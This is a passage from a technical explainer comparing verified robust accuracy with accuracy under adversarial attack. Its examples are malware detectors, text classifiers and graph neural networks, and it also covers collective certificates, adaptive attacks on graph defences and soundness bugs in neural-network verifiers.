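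Raising the deletion rate cannot close the gap. To certify $r$ edits by majority vote, the noise can keep at most about $0.69/r$ of the symbols in each copy. Certifying against changes to 1 percent of a file therefore leaves about 69 symbols per copy, and certifying against changes to 10 percent leaves about seven, whatever the file's length. Certifying against Disp's 17.2 KB would leave about ten bytes in each copy of a 250,000-byte file. If 5 percent of the votes were enough to classify a file as malicious, each copy could keep about 43 bytes, which is still very little to detect malware from.

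Chunk voting comes closer in size, since 17.2 KB is about 7 percent of a 250,000-byte file. But Disp and Slack change many separate places, each of which can touch extra chunks, so the scores for a single patch do not apply to them. GAMMA typically adds more bytes than the file itself contains, and the verified score for additions that large is zero.

For text, the value of a certified radius of a few words depends on the task. The CERT-ED paper shows a spam message that an attack called Clare disguised by inserting two words, which is within the message's certified radius of three. But a spammer can also rewrite the message or add a paragraph, and a radius of six words out of 228 offers little protection against that. For film reviews, even a radius of two may be too large, because replacing "loved" with "hated" takes one edit and should change the label.

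## What changes when one edit can affect many predictions?

Malware files are separate inputs, so editing one doesn't affect the predicted label of another. But the nodes in a citation or social network share one graph, so deleting a single edge can change the predicted labels of several nodes. Accuracy under the worst allowed edits can then mean two different things.

### Two worst cases on one graph

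Let $G$ be the graph, $B(G)$ its perturbation set, $T$ a set of $n$ test nodes, and $f_v(G')$ the label that node $v$ gets in the edited graph $G'$. In the node-by-node meaning, each node faces its own worst graph:

$$A_{\text{node}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v \in T}\ \min_{G' \in B(G)} \mathbf{1}\big[f_v(G') = y_v\big].$$

In the shared meaning, the attacker chooses one graph, and the classifier labels every node in it:

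$$A_{\text{shared}} = \min_{G' \in B(G)}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_v(G') = y_v\big].$$

The node-by-node score never exceeds the shared one. On any graph in $B(G)$, each node's term is at least its minimum over $B(G)$, so the accuracy on that graph is at least $A_{\text{node}}$. This holds for the graph with the lowest accuracy, so $A_{\text{node}} \le A_{\text{shared}}$.

The node-by-node score can be much lower than the shared score. Suppose a classifier labels five nodes correctly, each node's label can be flipped by changing a different edge, and no single change flips two labels. If the attacker can change one edge, the node-by-node score is 0/5 because every node has an edit that flips it. The shared score is 4/5 because the attacker must choose one edit for all five nodes, and it flips at most one label. If one edit could flip all five labels, both scores would be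 0.

A shared score of 4/5 doesn't guarantee the prediction for any particular node, because the attacker chooses which one to flip. The score also depends on how many nodes the evaluator counts. With 500 such nodes instead of five, the shared score would be 499/500 and the node-by-node score would still be 0. A shared score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the number of test nodes and the budget.

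### Combining single-node certificates

Counting the nodes that have their own certificates gives a lower bound on both scores, but it can be far below the shared score. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) introduced the first certificate designed for the shared score. Message passing has limited reach, so edits too far from a node can't affect its label and don't count against its certificate. An attacker who wants to flip nodes in distant parts of the graph has to divide the budget among them.

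For edge deletions, let $R(v)$ be the edges that can influence node $v$, and let $p_v$ be the smallest number of deletions for which $v$ has no certificate. The variable $b_e$ is 1 if the attacker deletes edge $e$, and $t_v$ is 1 if node $v$ loses its certificate. With a budget of $r$ deletions, the certified number of nodes is

$$\min_{b,\,t}\ |T| - \sum_{v \in T} t_v$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{e \in R(v)} b_e \ \ge\ p_v\, t_v \ \text{ for every } v \in T, \qquad \sum_e b_e \le r.$$

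The first constraint lets the attacker claim a node only after placing at least $p_v$ deletions within its reach. In the five-node example, every $p_v$ is 1. If no edge lies within reach of two nodes, the program returns 4, which is the true answer. If one edge lies within reach of all five, it returns 0, even though no single deletion flips two nodes. The single-node certificates record how many deletions a node withstands but not which ones are harmful, so the program must treat every deletion within reach as potentially harmful.

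The program works with any single-node certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that when it uses the smoothing certificates of Bojchevski and colleagues, its shared guarantee is the best possible from the vote shares and the nodes' reach alone.

Solving the program exactly is slow because $b$ and $t$ must be whole numbers. On Cora, the time for one certificate rose from under a second to 64 hours as the deletion budget grew, and the researchers could not go beyond about a dozen edits. In practice they relax it to a linear program, in which the attacker can delete part of an edge and claim part of a node. The linear program takes seconds for one kind of edit and still gives a valid lower bound. For edge deletions, the gap between the two versions was at most 4.3 percent where they could be compared.

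The relaxed program can certify fewer nodes than simple counting when budgets are small. Suppose three nodes are within reach of the same edge, each loses its certificate only after three deletions, and the budget is one deletion. All three nodes are safe, but the relaxed program lets the attacker delete the edge and count a third of each node as lost. The thirds add up to one node, so the program certifies only two. An evaluator can avoid this by setting $t_v = 0$ in advance for every node with $p_v > r$.

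The method doesn't help if the attacker can add edges anywhere. A new edge could then bring any node within reach of any other, so the program certifies no more than simple counting does.

### How much the certified number rises

The best-known result concerns node attributes, not edges. For a smoothed graph convolutional network on Citeseer, the average certifiable budget of attribute deletions rose from 7 to 352, or about one deletion for every six nodes. With the linear-programming certificates of Zügner and Günnemann, the average for attribute additions rose from 17 to 971. These averages weight each budget by the share of predictions certified at that budget, so a small share of predictions that stay certified at very large budgets can raise the average a lot.

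Schuchardt and colleagues tested edge deletions on Cora-ML, using noise that removes each edge with probability 0.4. At their sample size and confidence level, even a unanimous vote certifies a single node against at most 11 deletions, so certifying nodes one by one gives a score of zero for 12 or more. The collective certificate still covered some predictions when the attacker could delete 1,000 edges, an eighth of the total. Limiting the attacker to one deletion per node more than doubled the share of predictions covered at 1,000 deletions, although the single-node certificates don't take per-node limits into account.

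The program can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls, to model a fraudster with a fixed number of accounts. If each controlled node can lose at most 16 edges, the certified share eventually stops falling as the global budget grows, because the attacker has no more edges to delete.

Changing the score can also change which data set looks most robust. Against attribute deletions, single-node certificates gave their highest shares on Cora-ML, while the collective certificate gave its highest on PubMed. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this to differences in graph structure, which the collective certificate takes into account.

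All these shares count unchanged predictions, whether or not they are correct. To get a verified accuracy, the evaluator can include only the correctly classified test nodes in $T$, solve the program, and divide the result by the total number of test nodes.

### Attackers who add nodes

An attacker who creates fake accounts adds edges as well as nodes, so the method for deletions doesn't apply. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the number of edges per new node. Its smoothed classifier votes over copies of the graph with randomly deleted edges and nodes. In one setting, each edge is deleted with probability 0.9 and each node with probability 0.8, so a message from a fake node reaches a direct neighbour with probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$.

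The certificate assumes that a single message from a fake node can change the vote on that copy. A node keeps its label if the chance of receiving any such message is less than half the gap between the top two vote shares. That gap is at most 1, so the certificate always fails with 35 direct links, where the chance of receiving a message is $1 - 0.98^{35} = 0.507$.

An attacker with 50 fake nodes can connect all of them to any one target, so no target is certified individually. But the Citeseer evaluation allows each fake node only four edges, so 140 fake nodes have at most 560 edges. That is enough to give 35 direct links to only 16 of the 100 targets that Lai and colleagues tested.

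| Fake nodes | Certified node by node | Certified collectively |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% |

At 140 fake nodes, the collective certificate fails to certify about 19 targets, close to the 16 that direct links alone could break. Less decisive votes, two-step paths and the relaxation can explain the difference. The relaxation also explains why certifying nodes one by one does better at 20 fake nodes. On Cora-ML, with both deletion rates at 0.9, the node-by-node method certified every target against 100 fake nodes, while the collective method certified 90 percent. Both methods give valid lower bounds on the shared score, so an evaluator can compute both and report the larger.

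These percentages are higher than a verified accuracy would be, because the researchers chose the 100 targets from correctly labelled nodes. A Citeseer node has about 3.5 neighbours, and the noise is so strong that none of their messages reach it in about 93 percent of the copies. A typical node's label then depends almost entirely on its own attributes, as with the subgraph votes of Li and Wang.

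### Noise that varies across the graph

Some networks draw on the whole graph but give most weight to nearby nodes. Since every edit is within reach of every node, the method for strictly limited reach has nothing to work with. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, handle this by changing the noise. They divide the graph into clusters and, when labelling the nodes of one cluster, add little noise to the clusters most closely connected to it and more noise to the others. The resulting certificate for node $v$ has the form

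$$\sum_{d} w^{(v)}_d\, b_d < \eta^{(v)},$$

where $b_d$ is the number of edits in part $d$ of the input, $w^{(v)}_d$ is how sensitive the prediction is to edits there, and $\eta^{(v)}$ is the total it can withstand. Strong noise makes the weight small.

For example, suppose a graph has two equal clusters. Every node has weight 1 for edits in its own cluster, 0.1 for edits in the other, and a limit of 3. With a budget of four, an attacker can put all four edits into any one node's cluster, so no node has a certificate of its own. But breaking one cluster takes at least three edits, which leaves at most one, too few to break the other. A shared certificate therefore covers half of the nodes. The program that finds this split has the same form as before, with weights in place of the fixed reach.

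The graph experiments with localized smoothing cover edits to node attributes only. On Citeseer, localized and ordinary smoothing were compared using APPNP as the base classifier and the same total number of samples. Against attribute deletions, some locally smoothed models had average certified radii up to three times those of ordinary smoothing and were about 7 points more accurate. Part of the gain comes from a new single-node certificate, which beat the older one even with equal noise everywhere. On Cora-ML, localized smoothing increased the average radius by 20 percent but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Localized smoothing had weaker results for attribute additions, and with a six-layer graph convolutional network on Citeseer, ordinary smoothing certified larger radii for additions.

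### Which score fits the attacker?

The shared score assumes that the attacker commits to one edited graph before the classifier labels any nodes. This fits an attacker who wants to degrade a whole system, such as a competitor trying to spoil a shop's product categories, but not a fraudster who cares about one account. In the five-node example, the fraudster can get any chosen account misclassified by changing a single edge, so the node-by-node score of 0/5 describes the risk correctly.

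When several attackers act at once, they edit the same graph, but their budgets add up. If each of the five nodes belongs to a different fraudster who can change one edge, the shared budget is five edges, and all five predictions can flip. An attacker who can change the graph again between predictions is also closer to the node-by-node case, because each prediction can then be made on a different graph.

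The collective score suits attacks on training data well. As *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* points out, a model usually trains once and then labels every test point, so an attacker must use the same corrupted labels against all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) defines its collective score the same way, as the lowest share of test points that stay correct under one attack budget.

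Papers on node classification usually report the node-by-node score. Lai and colleagues describe most certification research on graph networks as node-by-node, and newer work often does the same. Lu and colleagues define robustness for one node at a time, so an attacker may need a different deletion for each of the 580 Cora nodes that RobLight found vulnerable to one deletion. Li and Wang also report certified accuracy with a separate attacker for each node. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate guarantee for each node even though all nodes share the same corrupted training data. Papers that report the shared score usually call it "collective".

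## How far apart are verified accuracy and accuracy under attack?

Verified robust accuracy ($V$) is a lower bound on true robust accuracy ($R$), and accuracy under attack ($A$) is an upper bound. The gap between $V$ and $A$ therefore splits into two parts:

$$A - V \;=\; \underbrace{(A - R)}_{\text{missed edits}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R - V)}_{\text{missing proofs}}.$$

The gap between accuracy under attack, $A$, and verified accuracy, $V$, consists of inputs that survive the attack but have no certificate. For each one, either an allowed edit fools the classifier and the attack missed it, or the input is robust and the verifier failed to prove it. If $V$ is 20 percent and $A$ is 70 percent, the classifier's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent.

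Trying every allowed edit, or running an exact verifier that finishes on every input, gives $R$ itself and so shows how much of the gap comes from missing proofs and how much from missed edits. Where neither is feasible, a better verifier can still show that part of the gap comes from missing proofs. In Maleki and Adibi's handwritten-digit example, adding a slower verifier closed 22 of the 34 points between the fast verifier's score and the upper bound, so at least those 22 points came from missing proofs. The other 12 could come from missing proofs or missed edits.

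### Attack and enumeration on the same text classifiers

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues attacked their text classifiers with HotFlip and then tried every allowed edit. HotFlip guesses which replacements would do the most damage by using the network's gradient, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Replacing a letter or a word is a larger change, so the guess can be wrong. Each cell below gives accuracy under HotFlip, followed by true robust accuracy.

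| Training | Film reviews, 3 typos | Film reviews, 3 synonyms | News articles, 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.5% / 10.3% | 71.3% / 69.8% | 75.4% / 65.1% |
| With random edits | 37.8% / 13.7% | 72.7% / 71.6% | 77.5% / 72.0% |
| With HotFlip edits | 74.9% / 25.8% | 76.8% / 74.6% | 85.5% / 81.6% |
| With interval bounds | 73.1% / 73.1% | 77.2% / 76.5% | 87.1% / 87.1% |

HotFlip overstated robust accuracy by more when it had more versions of an input to search. With synonyms, reviews had at most 5,136 versions, and the overstatement was at most 2.2 points. News articles had up to 260,282 versions, and the overstatement reached 10.3 points. With typos, film reviews had up to 1.4 million versions, and the overstatement reached 49.1 points.

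The table also shows which part of the gap is larger. For the network trained with HotFlip edits and tested on film-review typos, missed edits account for 49.1 points. Missing proofs can account for at most 25.8 points, because only 25.8 percent of the reviews are robust. Missing proofs are the larger part for the normally trained network when the edits are synonyms. There, HotFlip's missed edits account for only 1.5 points, while interval bounds failed to certify most of the reviews. Training with the bounds nearly eliminated both parts of the gap for film-review typos. HotFlip found every vulnerable review, and the bounds certified about as many reviews as enumeration did.

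Training against an attack can make that attack a poor test of robustness. On film-review typos, training with HotFlip edits raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38.4 points but true robust accuracy by only 15.5. Accuracy under attack can also understate the gain from training. On news articles, the same kind of training raised accuracy under HotFlip by 10.1 points and true robust accuracy by 16.5.

Choosing a classifier by its accuracy under attack can even lead to the wrong choice. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of training a character-level classifier of film reviews, allowing one wrong key and one other typo. The table shows two of them: training on edits found by HotFlip, and a version of A3T that tries every swap, deletion and insertion to find the most damaging one.

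| Typo allowed besides one wrong key | HotFlip training, under attack | HotFlip training, true | A3T with search, under attack | A3T with search, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One swap | 63.9% | 34.8% | 57.1% | 48.7% |
| One deletion | 67.1% | 38.0% | 62.5% | 44.8% |
| One insertion | 70.4% | 33.4% | 65.0% | 55.2% |

HotFlip training had the highest accuracy under attack of the five methods in every row, but A3T with search had the highest true robust accuracy, beating HotFlip training by 6.8 to 21.8 points. The gap between the two measures varied too widely between classifiers for a fixed correction to turn accuracy under attack into true robust accuracy. With an insertion allowed, the gap was 37.0 points for HotFlip training and 9.8 for A3T. On news articles with up to two swaps and two wrong keys near the start of the text, it was zero for A3T.

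Both groups could measure missed edits only because they kept the perturbation sets small enough to enumerate. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found the largest errors on the largest sets, so HotFlip may well miss more on sets too large to enumerate.

### How weak attacks flattered graph defences

Enumeration is rarely possible for large graphs, and many proposed defences come with no certificate, so accuracy under attack is often the only score. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 published defences against edge edits and found that almost none of the papers had tested a defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that particular defence. The usual test was to attack an ordinary graph network and then give the edited graph to the defended one. A defence can pass this test by blocking the edits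 that work best on the ordinary network.

They chose seven popular defences before running any experiments:

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | removes edges between nodes with dissimilar attributes |
| SVD-GCN | replaces the table of edges with a simplified approximation |
| ProGNN | learns a corrected graph during training |
| GNNGuard | gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes |
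| RGCN | represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain values |
| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median |
| GRAND | trains on copies with some node attributes blanked out |

For each defence, they plotted accuracy against the number of edits and measured the area under the curve. When the attacker targeted the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, because below that level, using that network would be a better defence.

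On Cora-ML, adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40 percent on average compared with the usual test, and the results on Citeseer were similar. The 40 percent refers to area, not to points of accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network. The worst was SVD-GCN, whose accuracy on Cora-ML was below 24 percent when the attacker could change 2 percent of the edges. GRAND and the median-based defence kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported.

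Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defence to be as robust as they could make it against the adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, and they tuned the undefended network in the same way, so poor settings do not explain these results.

A first working attack took about half an hour of work for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. A high score under attack can therefore mean either that a classifier is robust or that nobody has worked long enough on attacking it. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the strongest attack on a network was the one designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their edited graphs as a quick check for new defences, but they note that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had lacked the graphs made to attack it.

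Weak attacks also widen the gap by missing errors. Adaptive attacks showed that many of the SVD-GCN predictions that survived the usual attacks were wrong on some allowed graph, so no sound verifier could have certified them. Compared with accuracy under the usual attacks, a verifier that certified few of SVD-GCN's predictions would have looked too loose.

The main argument for certificates is that a sound one covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented. When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, and Mujkanovic and colleagues stress that even their own results are only upper bounds on robustness. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should have to show that it works, and they recommend adaptive attacks as the standard test. That is probably the best test available for defences without a usable certificate, but passing it proves nothing about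 edits the attack did not try.

### Why attacks and smoothing certificates are hard to compare

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report both verified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same trained networks. They attacked each network directly, then certified a smoothed version of it with the method of Bojchevski and colleagues. The smoothing noise removed each edge with probability 0.6 and added each missing edge with probability 0.01.

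An ordinary graph convolutional network had 72.0 percent clean accuracy on Citeseer. Its accuracy fell to between 51.7 and 54.7 percent when the attacker could change 10 percent of the edges, and to between 38.0 and 45.3 percent at 25 percent. The lower figure in each pair comes from an attack limited only by this global budget, and the higher one from an attack that was also limited to changing half of the edges at any node.

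The certificates for the smoothed version look much worse:

| Edits | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| 1 added edge | 15.6% |
| 2 added edges | 1.9% |
| 4 added edges | 0.0% |
| 1 deleted edge | 25.2% |
| 3 deleted edges | 12.0% |
| 5 deleted edges | 4.8% |

The certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, which is 33.7 points less accurate than the original network even before anyone edits the graph. The 36-point difference between 38.0 and 1.9 therefore doesn't measure how loose the proofs are.

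The noise is a likely cause. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of Citeseer with 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges. In a graph of that size, this noise would leave a typical node with about 1.4 of its 3.5 real neighbours and give it about 21 false ones.

The attacks also had a different kind of budget, shared across all the test nodes. With a 25 percent budget and Citeseer's average number of edges, that is about four edits for every ten test nodes. The certified scores apply the budget to each node separately, so "one edge" is the more demanding test in this respect. But the attacks could both add and delete edges, while each certified score in the table covers only additions or only deletions.

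With one added edge, the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy is between 15.6 percent, its verified score, and 38.3 percent, its accuracy on the unedited graph. Lowering the upper bound would require an attack on the smoothed classifier's vote, which takes a lot of compute because every trial edit needs many runs of the network. The certificates provide no lower bound for the original network, so an exact verifier would be a better choice there if the network is small enough.

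Other networks did far better with the same noise, as the table shows for Citeseer. Adversarial training means training on graphs that an attack edits throughout training. Here the attack could change up to 20 percent of the edges, with no limit per node. The network GPRGNN learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

| Network | Original: clean | Original: 25% of edges attacked | Smoothed: clean | Smoothed: verified, 3 additions |
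|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| Graph attention network, adversarial training | 73.1% | 59.8% | 28.2% | 2.9% |
| APPNP, adversarial training | 71.8% | 44.5% | 57.6% | 42.7% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9% | 52.6% | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 44.1% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.6% | 64.3% | 71.2% | 70.7% |

The smoothing method can therefore certify high scores with this much noise. The ordinary network scores badly because its votes on the noisy copies are often wrong or too divided, so its low score is partly due to the network, not just the proof.

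In the bottom row, verified accuracy (70.7 percent) is higher than accuracy under attack (64.3 percent). This would be impossible if both scores described the same classifier and the same edits, so the two columns do not bound the same quantity. The same thing happens on Cora-ML, where adversarially trained GPRGNN has a verified score of 78.7 percent at four additions and an accuracy of 69.0 percent under attack.

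Adversarially trained GPRGNN also shows how a classifier can score high on both verified accuracy and accuracy under attack by using the graph less. Its verified accuracy on Citeseer barely changes, from 71.2 percent with no edits to 70.4 percent with four additions. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training without a limit per node led the network to suppress most information from its neighbours. With such a limit, the network used the graph more, and its verified accuracy fell faster, from 72.3 to 67.9 percent.

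Gosch and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap disappears without the classifier becoming usefully robust. Many earlier studies included the test nodes in the training graph, so a classifier could store the original graph and use it instead of any edited version. They prove that such a classifier keeps its full clean accuracy under every attack. Because it is robust on that test, a verifier could in principle certify it, but the classifier would also ignore every genuine change to the graph. They found that an earlier adversarial training method owed most of its gains to a milder form of this problem. The method trained on predicted labels for the test nodes, which passed on information about the unedited graph. In their main experiments, they kept the test nodes out of training.

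### When the scores rank classifiers differently

On Citeseer with adversarial training, the graph attention network is more accurate than APPNP under attack (59.8 versus 44.5 percent), but its verified accuracy is lower (2.9 versus 42.7 percent). The noise is again a plausible explanation. The attention network was trained against an attacker who changes up to a fifth of the edges, whereas the noise adds about six times as many edges as the graph contains. The smoothed network correctly classifies only 28.2 percent of unedited nodes, so few correct predictions are left to certify.

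Zhu and colleagues found similar disagreements in a study of heterophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of different classes. They showed that harmful edits to graphs such as Cora, where most edges join nodes of the same class, add edges between classes or remove edges within a class. They therefore expected networks to be more robust if they process a node's own attributes separately from its neighbours', because edge edits don't change the node's own attributes.

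The table gives their results on Cora for six networks with this design and two without it. Nettack targets chosen nodes, and here it could make as many edits per target as the target has edges. Metattack is designed to lower accuracy over the whole test set, and it could change 20 percent of all edges. The last column sums verified accuracy over every combination of budgets for added and deleted edges except zero edits, so higher totals are better.

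| Network | Separate processing | Under Nettack | Under Metattack | Total of verified scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | yes | 58.3% | 62.6% | 10.11 |
| GPR-GNN | yes | 21.7% | 48.3% | 4.42 |
| FAGCN | yes | 26.1% | 60.1% | 4.30 |
| H2GCN | yes | 38.9% | 57.8% | 3.96 |
| GraphSAGE | yes | 36.7% | 54.7% | 2.16 |
| CPGNN | yes | 47.2% | 74.6% | 1.87 |
| Graph attention network | no | 13.9% | 41.7% | 1.61 |
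| Graph convolutional network | no | 18.3% | 32.0% | 1.40 |

The networks with separate processing rank above the two without it on all three scores, but the order among them varies a lot from score to score. CPGNN is by far the best of them under Metattack but the worst by certificates. GPR-GNN is second by certificates and the worst under both attacks. APPNP ranks first both under Nettack and by certificates, so how much the rankings disagree also depends on the attack.

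The rankings disagree partly because of how the experiment was designed. The attacks in this table changed the graph before training, so they also affected what the networks learned. The certificates cover edits made after training to the inputs of smoothed versions of the networks. When Zhu and colleagues ran Metattack after training, most networks lost less than two points on average, too little to separate them clearly. The rankings might agree more closely if the attacks and certificates covered the same edits to the same classifier.

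Verified accuracy and accuracy under attack can rank two classifiers differently without either score being wrong. Suppose one classifier has a verified score of 20 percent and an accuracy under attack of 70 percent, while another has 50 and 60 percent. The first has the higher accuracy under attack but the lower verified score, and either could have the higher true robust accuracy. The order is certain only if one classifier's verified score is above the other's accuracy under attack and both scores cover the same edits and test inputs.

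Zhu and colleagues describe certificates as complementary to attacks, because surviving Nettack and Metattack does not guarantee that a network would survive another attack. Successful attacks, in turn, produce specific damaging edits that anyone can check by running the classifier once, whereas a list of missing certificates gives an engineer nothing to repair. Attacks also work on networks and budgets too large for any current verifier.

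A network that ignores edges is a useful baseline for both scores because edge edits cannot change its accuracy. On Cora, such a network scored 64.6 percent over the whole test set, higher than seven of the eight networks in the table scored under Metattack. On the nodes that Nettack targeted, it scored 64.4 percent, higher than all eight scored under that attack.

### Checking a required level

Suppose a classifier must have a true robust accuracy of at least $L$ at a stated budget. The two scores can settle this as follows, apart from sampling error in the test set:

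| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| $V \ge L$ | the classifier meets the requirement |
| $A < L$ | the classifier fails the requirement |
| $V < L \le A$ | the scores leave the question open |

If a classifier must be at least 70 percent accurate on film reviews with up to three typos, the HotFlip attack is enough to rule out the normally trained network of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, which scores 36.5 percent under it. The network trained with HotFlip edits scores 74.9 percent under the attack, which does not prove that it meets the requirement, and enumeration shows that it fails, at 25.8 percent. The network trained with bounds passes, at 73.1 percent. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found enumeration too slow for four or more typos, so a decision in those cases would have to rest on the attack and the bounds.

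If verified accuracy is close to clean accuracy, an attack within the verified budget can lower accuracy only slightly. The RS-Del detector has a clean accuracy of 96.5 percent and a verified accuracy of 91 percent at 128 byte edits, so no attack within that budget could lower its accuracy by more than about 5.5 points, provided the certificates hold. For the chunk-voting detector of Gibert and colleagues, the limit is 2.6 points when the attacker overwrites one patch covering 10 percent of the file.

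Larger attacks such as Disp, however, change far more bytes than RS-Del can certify at this deletion rate, so its verified score at those budgets is zero no matter how well the detector works. RS-Del's certificates therefore cannot show that it meets a requirement at those budgets, although an attack could still show that it fails one.

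## What can make a reported verified score wrong or misleading?

A verified score is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the certificates prove the right property, the software is correct, and the proof covers the edits an attacker would make. Researchers have documented failures of each kind, and some change the score by 20 points or more.

### Proofs against a single rival class

SCIP-MPNN checks each prediction against only one other class, the next in numerical order. If the network predicts class 3, for example, the tool checks only class 4. Lu and colleagues call this "weak robustness". They ran RobLight with both this test and the full test against every other class, on four-layer networks that sum neighbours' vectors. Each task in the table is one node at one of four deletion budgets. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are small graphs in which an edge between two nodes is weak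 evidence of whether they share a class.

| Data | Tasks | Proved against one rival class | Proved against every rival class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 9,132 (84.3%) | 6,824 (63.0%) |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 11,930 (90.1%) | 10,216 (77.1%) |
| Cornell | 732 | 413 (56.4%) | 327 (44.7%) |
| Texas | 732 | 578 (79.0%) | 305 (41.7%) |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 815 (81.2%) | 645 (64.2%) |

The Cora counts differ by 2,308 tasks. RobLight left only six of the full tests undecided, so in nearly all of these tasks some set of deletions changes the label to a class that the weak test does not check.

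Checking every rival class fixes this and need not take longer. Liu and colleagues say that SCIP-MPNN uses the weak test to keep the problem tractable, but RobLight was faster on the full test. It averaged 0.22 seconds per Cora task, compared with 0.36 on the weak test, because an attack is easier to find when any wrong class will do. The full test took longer only for robust predictions.

Tools also treat ties differently. If an edit makes another class's score equal to the predicted class's, Lu and colleagues still count the prediction as robust, while Liu and colleagues count the edit as an attack. Exact ties are rare between ordinary decimal scores but more likely if the last layer replaces negative scores with zero, since several classes can then score exactly zero.

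### Solvers that disagree

Hojny and colleagues gave the same verification problems to two solvers, SCIP and Gurobi. For several problems, SCIP found an attack but Gurobi declared the problem infeasible, which falsely certified the prediction as robust.

Gurobi's developers fixed the bug, but Hojny and colleagues had no time to repeat all their experiments with the new release. They kept the old release and loosened one of the ReLU constraints by $10^{-11}$. This stopped the false proofs, but Gurobi then often returned solutions that violated other constraints beyond the permitted tolerance, so its reported attacks were no longer reliable.

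They therefore excluded every task on which the solvers disagreed. This makes the comparison of running times fairer, but it can distort the share of robust predictions. In their main experiment, they removed 85 of 6,000 tasks on ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 on MUTAG. Of the remaining 1,589 MUTAG tasks, 44 (2.8 percent) were robust. The true share of all 1,880 tasks could be anywhere from 2.3 percent, if none of the excluded tasks were robust, to 17.8 percent, if all of them were.

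Running the network on the edited graph would settle many of these disagreements. If the label changes, the attack is real and the other solver's proof is wrong. If it doesn't, the evaluator can count the task as undecided and keep it in the total. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by running SCIP-MPNN only with SCIP.

### Testing a verifier on known answers

Comparing tools reveals a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In a 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou certified every instance in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

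Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe this case and propose testing verifiers on inputs known not to be robust. They trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point near the edge of each input's allowed range and to classify the rest of the range correctly. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find. One of these attacks used 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that certifies any of the 206 inputs as robust has a bug.

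Verifiers can have bugs that make them certify vulnerable inputs as robust. A test of four verifiers found such bugs in three. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 19 of 20 vulnerable inputs to transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all nine vulnerable inputs to a network that averages neighbouring values. Both relied on auto_LiRPA, a tool by Xu and colleagues that computed bounds as if the averaging windows never overlapped. Because the two verifiers shared this code, their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed the error.

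*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this benchmark in which every instance had a counterexample. A tool that never certified anything would pass such a test, so a good test also needs inputs known to be robust. The next year's competition had a benchmark with 50 instances with counterexamples and 50 without, built from logic formulas with known answers.

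That competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. This rule is sensible, but a false proof can still be accepted when the counterexample is hard to find.

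These benchmarks use numerical inputs, so passing them doesn't show that a verifier handles edge edits correctly. A simple test for that is to run the network on every version of a small graph within one edge flip and compare the results with the verifier's answer.

### Rounding errors

A certificate can also be false because the proof assumes exact arithmetic while the computer rounds. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used a systematic search to find inputs to a pretrained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong answers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that find adversarial examples inside certified radii, including radii from a prominent network verifier.

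Both studies concern numerical changes, where rounding affects the measured size of the change as well as the scores. Structural edits are counted in whole numbers, so rounding affects only the scores. Graph networks add up neighbours' values, and the order of addition affects rounding. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Renumbering a graph's nodes can therefore change the last digits of a score, which could change a prediction with a tiny margin.

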